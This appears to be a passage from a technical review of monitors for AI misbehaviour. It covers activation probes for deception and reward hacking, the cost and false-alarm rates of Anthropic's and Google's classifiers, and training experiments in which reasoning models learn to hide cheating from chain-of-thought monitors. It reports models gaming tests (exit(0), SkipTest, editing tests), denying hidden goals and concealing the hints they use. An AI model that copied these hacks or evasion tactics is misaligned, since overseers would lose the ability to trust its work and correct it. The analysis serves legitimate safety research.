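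The written rules were nearly as effective. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile, and they undid most of the improvement by adding one sentence that told the model to disregard any rule that stopped it passing the tests. They didn't report the same attack on a capped model, so they haven't shown that capping resists it better.

An advantage of capping over blocking, as a response to a trigger, is that the agent receives no refusal or explanation from which it could learn what to avoid next time. But the agent may still hack in a way that the direction doesn't capture. With the cap at 0, six of the 60 runs hacked even though the software kept every reasoning token at or below the threshold in the layer concerned. With the cap at −8, two did.

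The direction also had some effect outside programming. On questions from School of Reward Hacks, a constant shift away from hacking reduced the hack rate from 42% to 28%. Meek and colleagues first had to choose new settings on 91 of the questions, because the activations had a different distribution from those in the programming tasks. A static filter with a fixed threshold would have the same problem whenever its traffic changed. They also steered the model towards hacking while it wrote short stories, and its characters lied more. In a story about a broken stereo, the share of lies rose from 45% to 90%. If the direction partly represents dishonesty in general, a filter that uses it might flag fiction about liars as well as hacks.

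### Probes for deception

Deception probes had already had a problem with false alarms on fiction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built in February 2025 from a very simple dataset. Each factual statement appeared twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They trained a logistic regression to tell from the model's activations which instruction had preceded the statement. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe would detect the intention to deceive, not whether the finished statement was true.

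The probe also worked in richer scenarios, including ones where a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety test. Its AUROC there (the chance that it scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one) was more than 0.96. But in later tests, such probes often flagged harmless role-play and fiction.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and tested the result on ten deception datasets. The average score was 0.69. On one dataset, in which models are pressured to contradict facts they have learned, the score was 0.37, worse than chance. They trained 2,000 variants and found that the wording of the two instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.80.

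Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained plenty of evidence of deception, but a probe trained on one kind of deception often couldn't detect another. Like text filters, probes are weak at detecting misbehaviour that hasn't been catalogued.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained only on neutral text failed when the style changed trivially, and that adding training examples in four styles made them work on new styles too. These probes reacted to an instruction to deceive, whether or not the model then succeeded in deceiving.

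Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this kind, *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts in which a model does or does not contradict something established earlier in the text. For the main test, they instructed agents to carry out a hidden side task alongside the user's task. After each step, they asked the model whether it had done anything the user did not ask for, filled in "Yes" and "No" in turn as its answer, and compared the probe's scores for the two.

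In sabotage scenarios tested by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best language model that read the actions. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1%, where one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a strong open model. The researchers set each threshold on the test's own honest steps, which an operator can't do in advance. They also withheld the agent's reasoning from the language models, so the results don't show that probes beat monitors that read the chain of thought.

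In a second test, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny having any such goal. They compared these lies with truthful denials of goals the model didn't have. Because the wording of a denial doesn't show whether it is true, this test comes closer to measuring what only activations can reveal. The probe caught 94% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 2%. When the prompt said that the customer was on the free tier, the model behaved normally but still denied the goal, and the probe caught only 2% of those denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is serving free-tier customers. A filter of this kind could therefore miss a harmful tendency until a situation triggers it.

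A probe with a high AUROC can also have poor recall at the thresholds operators need. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57% of the deceptive trajectories at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 19% at a threshold that flagged 1%. If turns were independent, an honest run of 50 turns would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at the 2% threshold. The probe read a small model's activations while that model replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini, so its score shows how the small model represents Gemini's deception, not what happened inside Gemini.

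### Models that represent being tested

Nearly all of these results come from staged misbehaviour, which matters if models behave differently in tests than in real use. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, gave three open models 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. One version of each request named a plausible website or organisation, and the other named an obviously invented one. A judge model picked out passages of reasoning about whether the user was testing the model, and passages that dealt only with the task. A linear probe on the average activations over a passage distinguished the two kinds with 93% to 95% accuracy on new prompts. For one of the models, accuracy fell from 95% to 85% when the probe read only the last token of the reasoning. The probe reacted to individual words such as "testing" and to phrases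 such as "even if they do" when applied token by token.

Abdelnabi and Salem then edited the model's weights along the probe's direction to strengthen or weaken this state. The table shows how often each model carried out harmful requests that named real universities, such as forging a transcript.

| Model | Unedited | More test awareness | Less test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 56% | 29% |
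| Qwen3-32B | 20% | 22% | 42% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 28% | 9% |

The state affects behaviour differently in the two models. Qwen3 became far more willing to do harm when the edit suppressed the state, so a safety test of the unedited model might understate the risk in real use. For QwQ, such a test might overstate it. An operator therefore can't apply a standard correction to a catch rate from staged cases.

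Wang and colleagues overstate this study's findings in their survey, where they take it as causal proof that deception and the intent to hack move into deep layers, where text monitors cannot detect them. The experiment measured compliance with harmful requests, not reward hacking. Its labels came from passages in which the models wrote about being tested, and a monitor that read the reasoning could have found those passages too.

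### Whether the internal signal can be hidden

The survey's strongest claim for activation filters is based on the experiments with adapters. Longer reasoning raised the internal score, from which Wang and colleagues conclude that real-time monitoring turns reasoning into an "unmaskable diagnostic signal". The claim overstates even these results, because the increase was weak or absent in Qwen.

The experiments also couldn't have shown that models are unable to hide the signal. Wilhelm and colleagues taught their models to hack but never rewarded them for keeping the probe's score low. Meek and colleagues never trained Qwen3.5-27B against their probe, and they warn, citing other work, that capable models can learn to obfuscate their activations under optimisation pressure. High recall without that pressure doesn't show whether the signal would survive it or quickly disappear.

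To test the claim, researchers would need to train a model that gains reward from hacking and loses reward whenever the probe fires. If the probe's score fell but the model kept hacking, they would also need to train a new probe on the resulting model. If the new probe detected the hacking, that would show that the evidence had moved within the activations. If it failed, that would suggest that the evidence had become much harder to extract.

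Because a static filter's verdicts never train the model, its probe only has to work on the model as the developer delivers it, even if further training could mask the signal. The detection studies give some evidence that a probe can do this when no similar probe was used in training, but very little when the developer has already used one to penalise the model or to choose between versions of it.

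## Measured computing cost, delay and false alarms in production

A filter that runs on all of a model's traffic adds to the cost of every answer, though nearly all of them contain nothing wrong. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that a filter as capable as the model itself could double the computing bill. The best measurements of cheaper designs come from filters that detect harmful requests. A filter for reward hacking would cost about as much only if it could use the same design.

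### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers*, which Anthropic published in January 2025, describes a system in which two language models acted as classifiers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the answer as Claude wrote it. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The practical version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for both classifiers. It increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

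The 23.7% overhead is an estimate based on prices. Anthropic's researchers took 1,000 real exchanges, averaging about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens, and compared the price of having Haiku read them with the price of Sonnet's answers. About 97% of what the classifiers read was input, so most of the overhead came from reading long prompts a second time. The percentage overhead would be lower for a service with short prompts and long answers, because a classifier only reads the answer, and reading a token costs less than writing one.

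The refusal figure is also rough. An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic described the increase as not statistically significant when it announced the system. The researchers chose thresholds that allowed up to 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on one set of test conversations, so the result partly reflects how many false alarms they were willing to accept. The constitution covered only chemical weapons. With a constitution that added biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

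### How the successor works

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, describes how Anthropic reduced the compute its classifiers used in several steps, although the first step increased it. Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then reads the answer in batches of tokens while the model is still writing. The same paragraph can be harmless as a reply to one question and dangerous as a reply to another, so a filter that reads only the answer can't always tell which it is. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced, because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers that a smaller model had read before.

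Anthropic then built a cascade, in which a cheap first-stage model reads all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $p$ of exchanges reaches the second stage, the average cost is

$$\text{cost} = c_1 + p\,c_2.$$

The first-stage model cost about a third as much as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The average cost was therefore

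$$\tfrac{1}{3}c_2 + 0.1\,c_2 \approx 0.43\,c_2,$$

which is less than half the cost of running the second-stage model on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433 of this, or 77%, the same share that Anthropic reports. Passing on fewer exchanges would not have saved much more. Even with $p=0$, the cost would have fallen by only another 23%, so any large saving had to come from a cheaper first stage.

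A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing but doesn't bother the user, since the second stage makes the decision. Anthropic could therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal test sets. Recall still depends heavily on the first stage, because the second stage only checks cases that the first has flagged.

The cheaper first stage was a linear probe on the activations of the model that writes the answer. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, one multiplication and one addition per activation come to

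$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

operations per token. A separate language model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to judge an answer before it is complete. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe to give the shared opening a 50% chance of harm. Anthropic's method avoids this by giving the error at each token $t$ the weight

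$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability, averaged over the latest 16 tokens. If three of these scores are −4, −4 and 3, the last one carries 99.8% of the weight, and the probe can treat the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless answer, the same rule concentrates the penalty on the probe's most confident false alarm. That is the costliest mistake in live use, because a single flag ends the answer.

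The probe had its own weakness, which was that it flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. But it also made different mistakes from them. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final system therefore combines the probe's score with that of a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

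If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, so a low score from the classifier can cancel a fairly high one from the probe.

| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 0.050% |

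### What the two sets of figures measure

The table gives computing as a percentage of what the older filter needed, not of what the model needed, so a value of 3.5 means that the final system needs 3.5% of the computing that the separate input and output classifiers needed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same work, puts the overhead relative to the model at roughly 1% if the system ran on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. That is plausible, since 3.5% of the first system's 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%. The percentage depends on the size of the model. If the same filter ran on a model that needed a fifth as much computing, it would add about 5%.

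The cascade formula explains the last two rows well. With a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, the cascade should use about $0.055\,c_2$, compared with $0.43\,c_2$ for the earlier cascade. Both rows fit the formula if running the second-stage model on all traffic would use about 64 on the table's scale. An operator can use this to estimate the compute needed to catch misbehaviour that is harder to recognise. If honest and hacked coding sessions looked so alike that the probe had to pass on 30% of them, the compute would rise from 3.5 to about 19, which is 5% to 6% of the compute used to run Opus 4.0.

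Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, but the original rate, 0.38% in January 2025, was measured differently. It is the difference between refusal rates with and without classifiers in a sample of conversations, for a system that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.073% in the table is the share of individual queries that a later version of the same two-classifier design refused in production, with new thresholds and a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon. A conversation can contain many queries, so the share of conversations with a refusal will normally be higher than the share of queries refused. Within the table, the rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Some of the variation may come from differences in traffic, since Anthropic deployed the systems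 at different times.

The table counts all refusals, including correct ones, so the share of harmless queries refused must be slightly lower. But an average over all users is a poor guide to the rate for the people most likely to trigger the filter. For instance, the first system's extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. A filter for reward hacking could have a low average rate and still repeatedly interrupt developers whose job is to rewrite tests.

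### Probes that fail on long inputs

Google DeepMind found that a probe that needs little compute can perform well in development and then miss nearly everything on a different kind of input. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, although Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens. For the long-prompt test, they placed attack requests before, after or between large collections of computer code, bringing the prompts close to that limit. The table also includes Gemini models instructed to act as filters.

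| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
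| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The linear probe failed because it averaged its scores over all the tokens in the prompt. If 200 harmful tokens score 5 and 900,000 ordinary ones score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

An attention probe instead computes a weighted average, and it learns which tokens to weight more heavily. This works until the prompt has so many ordinary tokens that their combined weight exceeds that of the harmful ones. If each of the 200 harmful tokens has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, they make up 95% of the total weight in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, but only 18% in a prompt of 900,000.

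MultiMax, one of the remedies, takes the highest score anywhere in the prompt. The probe has several heads, each with its own learned weights $v_h$, and adds up their highest scores:

$$f = \sum_h \max_j \, v_h^{\top} y_j,$$

where $y_j$ is a processed version of the activations at token $j$. The MultiMax probe missed hardly any long attacks, but a maximum also picks up stray high scores, and the probe flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of them.

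The researchers got a better balance by computing weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeping the highest. A single stray score then has less influence, while a harmful sentence can still fill a window. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but it increased the training cost 22-fold because the activations for so many tokens did not fit in the chips' memory and the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

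Long inputs matter even more for agents, whose transcripts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens with a single edited test in the middle. Meek and colleagues found that the highest score before an action predicted a hack better than the average score did, which fits the Gemini results. Anthropic's probe uses a moving average that favours recent tokens, which should prevent the worst dilution of the signal. But Anthropic cut the test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens when it compared the probe with separate classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how well the probe works on much longer ones.

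False alarms were also more common than in Anthropic's production figures. The rolling-window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security. The researchers chose thresholds with a formula that weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a security question less than half as heavily. These rates come from test sets, and Google may use different thresholds in the probes it has deployed for Gemini. All of these probes read only the user's prompt, so they could not catch a hack the model comes up with by itself.

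### Spending more only on uncertain cases

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, with a different rule from Anthropic's. Anthropic's probe sends every high-scoring exchange to the second stage. The Gemini cascade passes prompts with a low probe score, flags those with a high score, and sends only those in between to a language model.

This cascade had a lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The cascade formula implies that it sent roughly 2% of prompts to Flash, if those were of average length. The error rate was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash. Sending more made the results worse, because Flash's answers began to replace the probe's correct classifications. The researchers caution that the margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the gain in accuracy is much less certain than the saving in cost.

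A probe can also vary its own computing without calling a language model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend a linear probe with terms that respond to combinations of activations. Let $z$ be the model's activations, averaged over the prompt. The score is

$$P(z) = w_0 + w^{\top}z + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}^{\top}z)^k.$$

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The term with $k=2$ can respond when two activations are high together, even if neither is informative alone. Later terms cover larger combinations. Training adds one term at a time and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so the probe gives a usable answer at every stage.

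In use, the probe computes the linear part first and converts it into a probability of harm. If the probability is below $\tau$ or above $1-\tau$, the probe stops. Otherwise, it adds the next term and checks again. With $\tau = 0.1$, it would stop immediately on a prompt with a 4% probability but continue on one with 60%. Oldfield and colleagues report that this early exit often matched the accuracy of the full probe while using only slightly more parameters per prompt, on average, than a linear probe.

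The gains were small, however. On a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, the full probe's F1 was 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe's across four open models. Both probes scored above 95 on examples held out from the training data, but between 83 and 89 on the separate test set. The drop from changing the data was far larger than the gain from the extra terms.

Early exit also saves very little computing in absolute terms. Each extra term takes 64 times as much work as the linear part, so the full probe takes 257 times as much as a linear one. With 4,096 activations, that is only about two million operations for a whole prompt, whereas a small language model needs billions for each token. A stronger probe could still save money as the first stage of a cascade if it sent fewer cases to the language model, and Oldfield and colleagues suggest adding such a model as a last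 stage. Because their probe averages over the prompt, it would probably have the same trouble with long inputs as Google's linear probe.

These operation counts also explain why the survey by Wang and colleagues rates monitoring with sparse autoencoders as computationally demanding, although a plain probe adds very little computation. With 4,096 activations and the 8,000 features that Wilhelm and colleagues used, converting activations into features takes about 66 million operations per token in each layer. For the four layers they monitored, the total is about 262 million operations per token, 700 times as many as for the all-layer probe in Anthropic's example.

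Even so, this is only about 3% of what a language model with four billion parameters would need. An autoencoder with a million features would need as much as that language model, even if it monitored only one layer. The "high" rating is therefore fair compared with a plain probe, but some autoencoder filters would need less than a small model that reads text. The operator also has to train an autoencoder for each monitored layer, and probably again whenever the developer replaces the model.

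### Filters that reason

Filters that write out their reasoning use much more computing. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that compares outputs with a detailed list of policy categories. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing. If that total includes the filter, the filter adds about 19% to the computing used for everything else. The 16% can't be compared fairly with Anthropic's 1%, because it is a maximum rather than an average and OpenAI's policies cover far more than weapons.

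The number of tokens a filter writes helps explain its cost. In Anthropic's 2025 estimates, language models instructed to reason before judging a prompt and an answer wrote about 480 tokens across the two checks. The answers averaged about 600 tokens, so the filter wrote about 80% as much as the model it was checking. The trained classifiers wrote one token for the prompt and none for the answer.

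OpenAI reduces computation by using small, fast classifiers to pick out exchanges on a sensitive subject, such as biology, and pass them to Safety Reasoner. This works well if the subject is a small part of the traffic. A first stage for reward hacking would have to look for signs of the hack itself, because hacks aren't tied to a subject and selecting everything about programming would pass on nearly all of a coding agent's work. Detecting those signs is harder for a small model than recognizing a subject.

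Anthropic's auto-mode filter for Claude Code also runs its reasoning stage only on actions that a quicker first stage has flagged. The reasoning stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but the filter still blocks 0.4% of harmless actions.

Agents take so many actions that even this low rate can disrupt a session. If false alarms were independent, a session with 200 harmless actions that all went through the filter would have a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. Most wrong blocks would only slow the agent down, since it can try another approach. An agent would take an average of 5,000 harmless actions to reach auto mode's limit of twenty refusals in a session through false alarms alone. In practice, false alarms probably come in clusters, because an agent that needs one unusual command is likely to need several. Clusters could trigger the limit sooner, since three refusals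 in a row have the same effect as twenty in a session.

### When the check runs

The delay a filter causes depends mainly on whether it runs while the model writes, before an action takes effect, or after the session has ended, and less on how much computing it uses.

Checking an answer while it streams to the user adds little delay, but part of a harmful answer may reach the user before the filter stops it. In Anthropic's test of its first system on about 10,000 harmful attempts, the classifiers blocked 96.7% when they could read the full answer. The researchers then cut each answer off at the token where the output classifier would have stopped it, and 117 of the shortened answers still contained harmful information. Counting these as failures lowers the share blocked in time to about 95.5%. Any delay between flagging an answer and stopping it also lets more text through. In an earlier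 test of the prototype, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Streaming also makes false alarms harder to avoid, because the filter scores an answer repeatedly as it grows and a decision to stop can't be undone. Averaging scores over recent tokens protects against stray high scores but delays detection of real problems. Suppose each new token counts for half of the running average and the threshold is 0.9. If the score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the average passes the threshold at the fourth token. That delay hardly matters in a long answer, but it might when the output is a short password.

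An agent's commands are different, because writing a command does no harm until the software runs it. The filter can wait for the whole command and judge it before anything happens. The agent then has to pause for each check, and in a cascade the average delay follows the same formula as the cost:

$$\text{delay} = d_1 + p\,d_2.$$

In an invented example, if the first stage takes 0.3 seconds, the second takes 5 seconds, and 9% of actions reach the second, the average delay is 0.75 seconds per action, or two and a half minutes over 200 actions. A probe could shorten the delay because its score is ready almost as soon as the model finishes writing the command. The operator can also exempt actions that are easy to undo, as Anthropic does with edits inside the user's project.

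A filter that runs after a session can read the complete record, including test results and the agent's final report, without making anyone wait. OpenAI reviews the work of its internal coding agents this way, and the contrastive method of Deshpande and colleagues also needs finished runs. A filter that runs this late can't prevent an agent from deleting a branch or leaking a password. A hacked test is easier to deal with, provided the review happens before anyone relies on the code.

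False alarms at this stage take up reviewers' time instead of interrupting users. Suppose an operator checks 100,000 sessions a day with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and a person needs five minutes to clear each false alarm. Reviewers would spend about 42 hours a day on wrongly flagged sessions.

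## Training experiments with monitors that read reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal hacks that are hard to detect from its actions, but developers can lose this advantage by training the model against the monitor. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found both effects in one set of experiments, and much of the later work on concealment builds on their results.

### Watching a model during its training

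The researchers used GPT-4o with a fixed prompt to monitor a reasoning model during its training. The reasoning model was more advanced than OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and it had to add features to code repositories so that all the unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program, would pass. During training it discovered two hacks that worked on nearly every task. It could call `exit(0)`, which exploited a bug to end the program before all the tests had run, or raise a `SkipTest` exception, which made the testing software skip the tests.

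A plain text search finds both hacks, so the researchers could count how many instances each version of the monitor missed. Both versions read the model's commands and outputs, and one also read its chain of thought.

| What the monitor read | Recall, `exit(0)` | Recall, `SkipTest` | Recall, both hacks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

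Precision here is the share of flags that fell on one of the two known hacks. The monitor looked for any kind of cheating and caught other hacks too, so the real share of correct flags was probably higher. In some runs, the model decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution. In another run, it wrote its own version of the Python library pandas to overwrite the functions that checked its work. In ordinary use, precision would be lower because hacks are rarer.

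The 95% figure also covers only two hacks, both simple enough for a text search to find. Baker and colleagues say they came across few hacks that the monitor missed, but they didn't search systematically.

GPT-4o was a much weaker programmer than the model it watched, but the gap mattered less because recognising a written plan to skip the tests takes less skill than working out what a change to a testing framework does. Even the smaller GPT-4o-mini caught some of the hacks. A filter that needs little computing may therefore be enough to monitor a strong model, as long as that model's reasoning stays readable.

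OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, later compared the two kinds of access on a much wider set of tasks. A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better overall than one that read only actions and answers. An exception was a group of tasks in which the model's tools failed and the model could falsely claim to have finished. Such a lie takes no planning, and the model's reasoning sometimes contained no sign of it.

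### Putting the verdict into the reward

In their second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on similar tasks. The model could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. They counted a run as cheating if the code passed all the tests as the model left them but failed at least one of the original tests. This measure misses hard-coded answers, but the researchers observed that the model learned to edit the tests more easily than it learned any other hack.

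This time the GPT-4o monitor read only the chain of thought. When the reward depended only on the tests, the model soon learned to cheat and wrote openly about doing so. By the middle of training, the monitor caught nearly every instance of cheating.

The researchers then repeated the training but rewarded the model only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. This model wrote more real solutions than the first and cheated less often, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. In a typical run, the model wrote in its reasoning about sensible repairs and functions worth checking, then changed a test so that it would always pass.

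Early in training, the penalised model solved more tasks honestly than a comparison model whose flagged attempts the researchers discarded, and it cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, its rate of undetected cheating began to rise quickly. A developer who could measure cheating independently of the monitor might stop before that point and keep the gain. Without such a measure, the developer would see only that the monitor had stopped flagging attempts, and could not tell whether the model had become honest or had learned to hide its cheating.

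A monitor that also read the actions would probably have caught these edits. Baker and colleagues say that hacks this simple could succeed only because the monitor read the reasoning alone. They expect complicated hacks to be harder to hide for now, because a model may need to plan them in writing. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to evade a particular monitor, but other filters might still detect its cheating.

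### The same monitor as a static filter

The comparison with discarded attempts is also the closest these experiments come to testing a static filter. The researchers froze each model at several stages of training and let it try a task up to 32 times, stopping when the monitor accepted an attempt. The monitor's verdicts did not change the model or the prompt.

Few of the unpenalised model's accepted attempts were hacks at any stage of training. Later in training, the model cheated so openly and so often that the monitor often rejected all 32 attempts. If a monitor rejects 99% of attempts, for example, it will reject all 32 about 72% of the time. An operator would notice that every attempt had been rejected. The penalised model almost always got an attempt accepted, and the filter barely changed how often it cheated.

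Both models had the same filter but different training, which supports the view that concealment came from feeding the monitor's verdicts into the reward. The result doesn't settle whether a filter can cause concealment during use, because every attempt started afresh and the model never learned that the monitor had rejected an earlier one. Testing an agent that sees a refusal and tries again would require a separate experiment.

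A frozen monitor can still affect training indirectly. While training the more advanced model, Baker and colleagues used the monitor's flags to find and fix bugs in the training tasks. These fixes removed opportunities only for the hacks the monitor could detect, so training could still reinforce the ones it missed. The researchers found no evidence of this and expected the effect to be much weaker than a direct penalty's.

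### Judges that explanations can sway

A monitor that reads only the finished work can also train a model to tailor its output to the monitor. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems without any chain of thought. The model could earn the full reward by replacing the function that ran the tests. A much larger Qwen model judged each program, and the researchers penalised the ones it flagged. They repeated the training ten times with the data in a different order, and most runs still ended in reward hacking.

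The hacks looked different in training with the judge. The share with an explanation after the code rose from 5% in unmonitored training to 29%, and the share with printed, labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes (about 0.03), so neither explains much of the failure by itself.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked as well as the real judge or better, even when the judge had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. With the 90% monitor, the average reward was about 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an attempt at an honest solution, so training favoured honest work.

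Randomness is less helpful in a static filter, because a blocked action may pass if the agent resubmits it. A filter that makes the same errors each time is safer against such retries, provided the model has not already learned in training to exploit those errors.

That condition can fail in practice. While monitoring OpenAI's training runs, Guan and colleagues saw a few cases in which text in the model's final answer fooled their monitor. The model seemed to have written that text to fool the separate system that scored its answers for reward.

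Penalties can work in some cases. Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned from the programming tasks to two other settings, medical questions and short biographies, and some of their redesigned monitors brought reward hacking back to its level before training. They also found that monitors that intervened more strongly suppressed more hacking, but models were more likely to learn to evade them.

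### When training on outputs changes the reasoning

Penalising only the final output doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the reasoning can change too. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) proposes two causes.

If training makes a model less likely to mention cheating in its answers, it may also become less likely to mention cheating in its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* calls this parametric spillover and distinguishes it from conditional spillover, which arises because a model writes its answer after its reasoning and the two tend to share content.

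An invented example shows how conditional spillover works. Suppose a model always cheats, and training subtracts 1 from the reward whenever the answer admits it. If the reasoning mentions the cheat, the answer admits it 80% of the time. If the reasoning does not, the answer admits it 20% of the time. The average penalties are then

$$0.8 \times 1 = 0.8 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning applies the reward to the whole response, so it reinforces reasoning that doesn't mention the cheat, while the model cheats just as much as before.

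Drori and colleagues propose a remedy for each cause. One, called Mind & Face, uses separate models for the reasoning and the answer, so the two don't share weights. The other, reward targeting, applies the penalty for an answer only to the answer's tokens. In the example, this would remove the 0.6 advantage of silent reasoning, although the penalty could still affect the reasoning somewhat through shared weights.

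Nearly every commercial model has had training on its outputs, so spillover may leave a static filter that reads reasoning with less evidence than the developer assumes. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models reveal much less of their thinking than OpenAI's because they don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their answers, so pressure on one also affects the other. It considers this more important than the technical errors that accidentally exposed reasoning to the reward, but offers it as a guess.

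### Concealment on unfamiliar tasks

A further experiment tested whether concealment spreads to tasks outside the training. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B four kinds of multiple-choice question, each with a misleading hint. The hint could be a wrong score from a grader, a user's mistaken belief, a set of tests that a faulty program would pass, or a benefit for choosing an immoral option. The researchers instructed the models in the prompt to ignore the hint, but rewarded them for using it.

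In some runs, a second language model penalised any mention of the hint in the chain of thought. In others, it penalised mentions only in a short summary that the model being trained wrote afterwards. The researchers trained on three kinds of question and tested on the fourth and on a set of medical questions in which users stated dangerous false beliefs.

Models trained with either penalty kept following hints on tasks outside their training, but did not mention this in their reasoning. One model trained with only the summary penalty pretended to be unsure about basic first aid for burns, then recommended the essential oils that the user believed in. Other responses contained empty remarks about the wording of the question, or reasoning that looked normal but never mentioned the hint.

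Concealment spread less consistently than these examples suggest. The published graphs show the clearest cases from four training runs. Special tags marked the hints during training. When the researchers removed the tags and tested the Qwen3-8B model that had been trained against the reasoning monitor, concealment carried over clearly to only two of the four kinds of question. The hints were also easy to use without any written reasoning, so the experiment gives little information about hacks that a model has to plan step by step.

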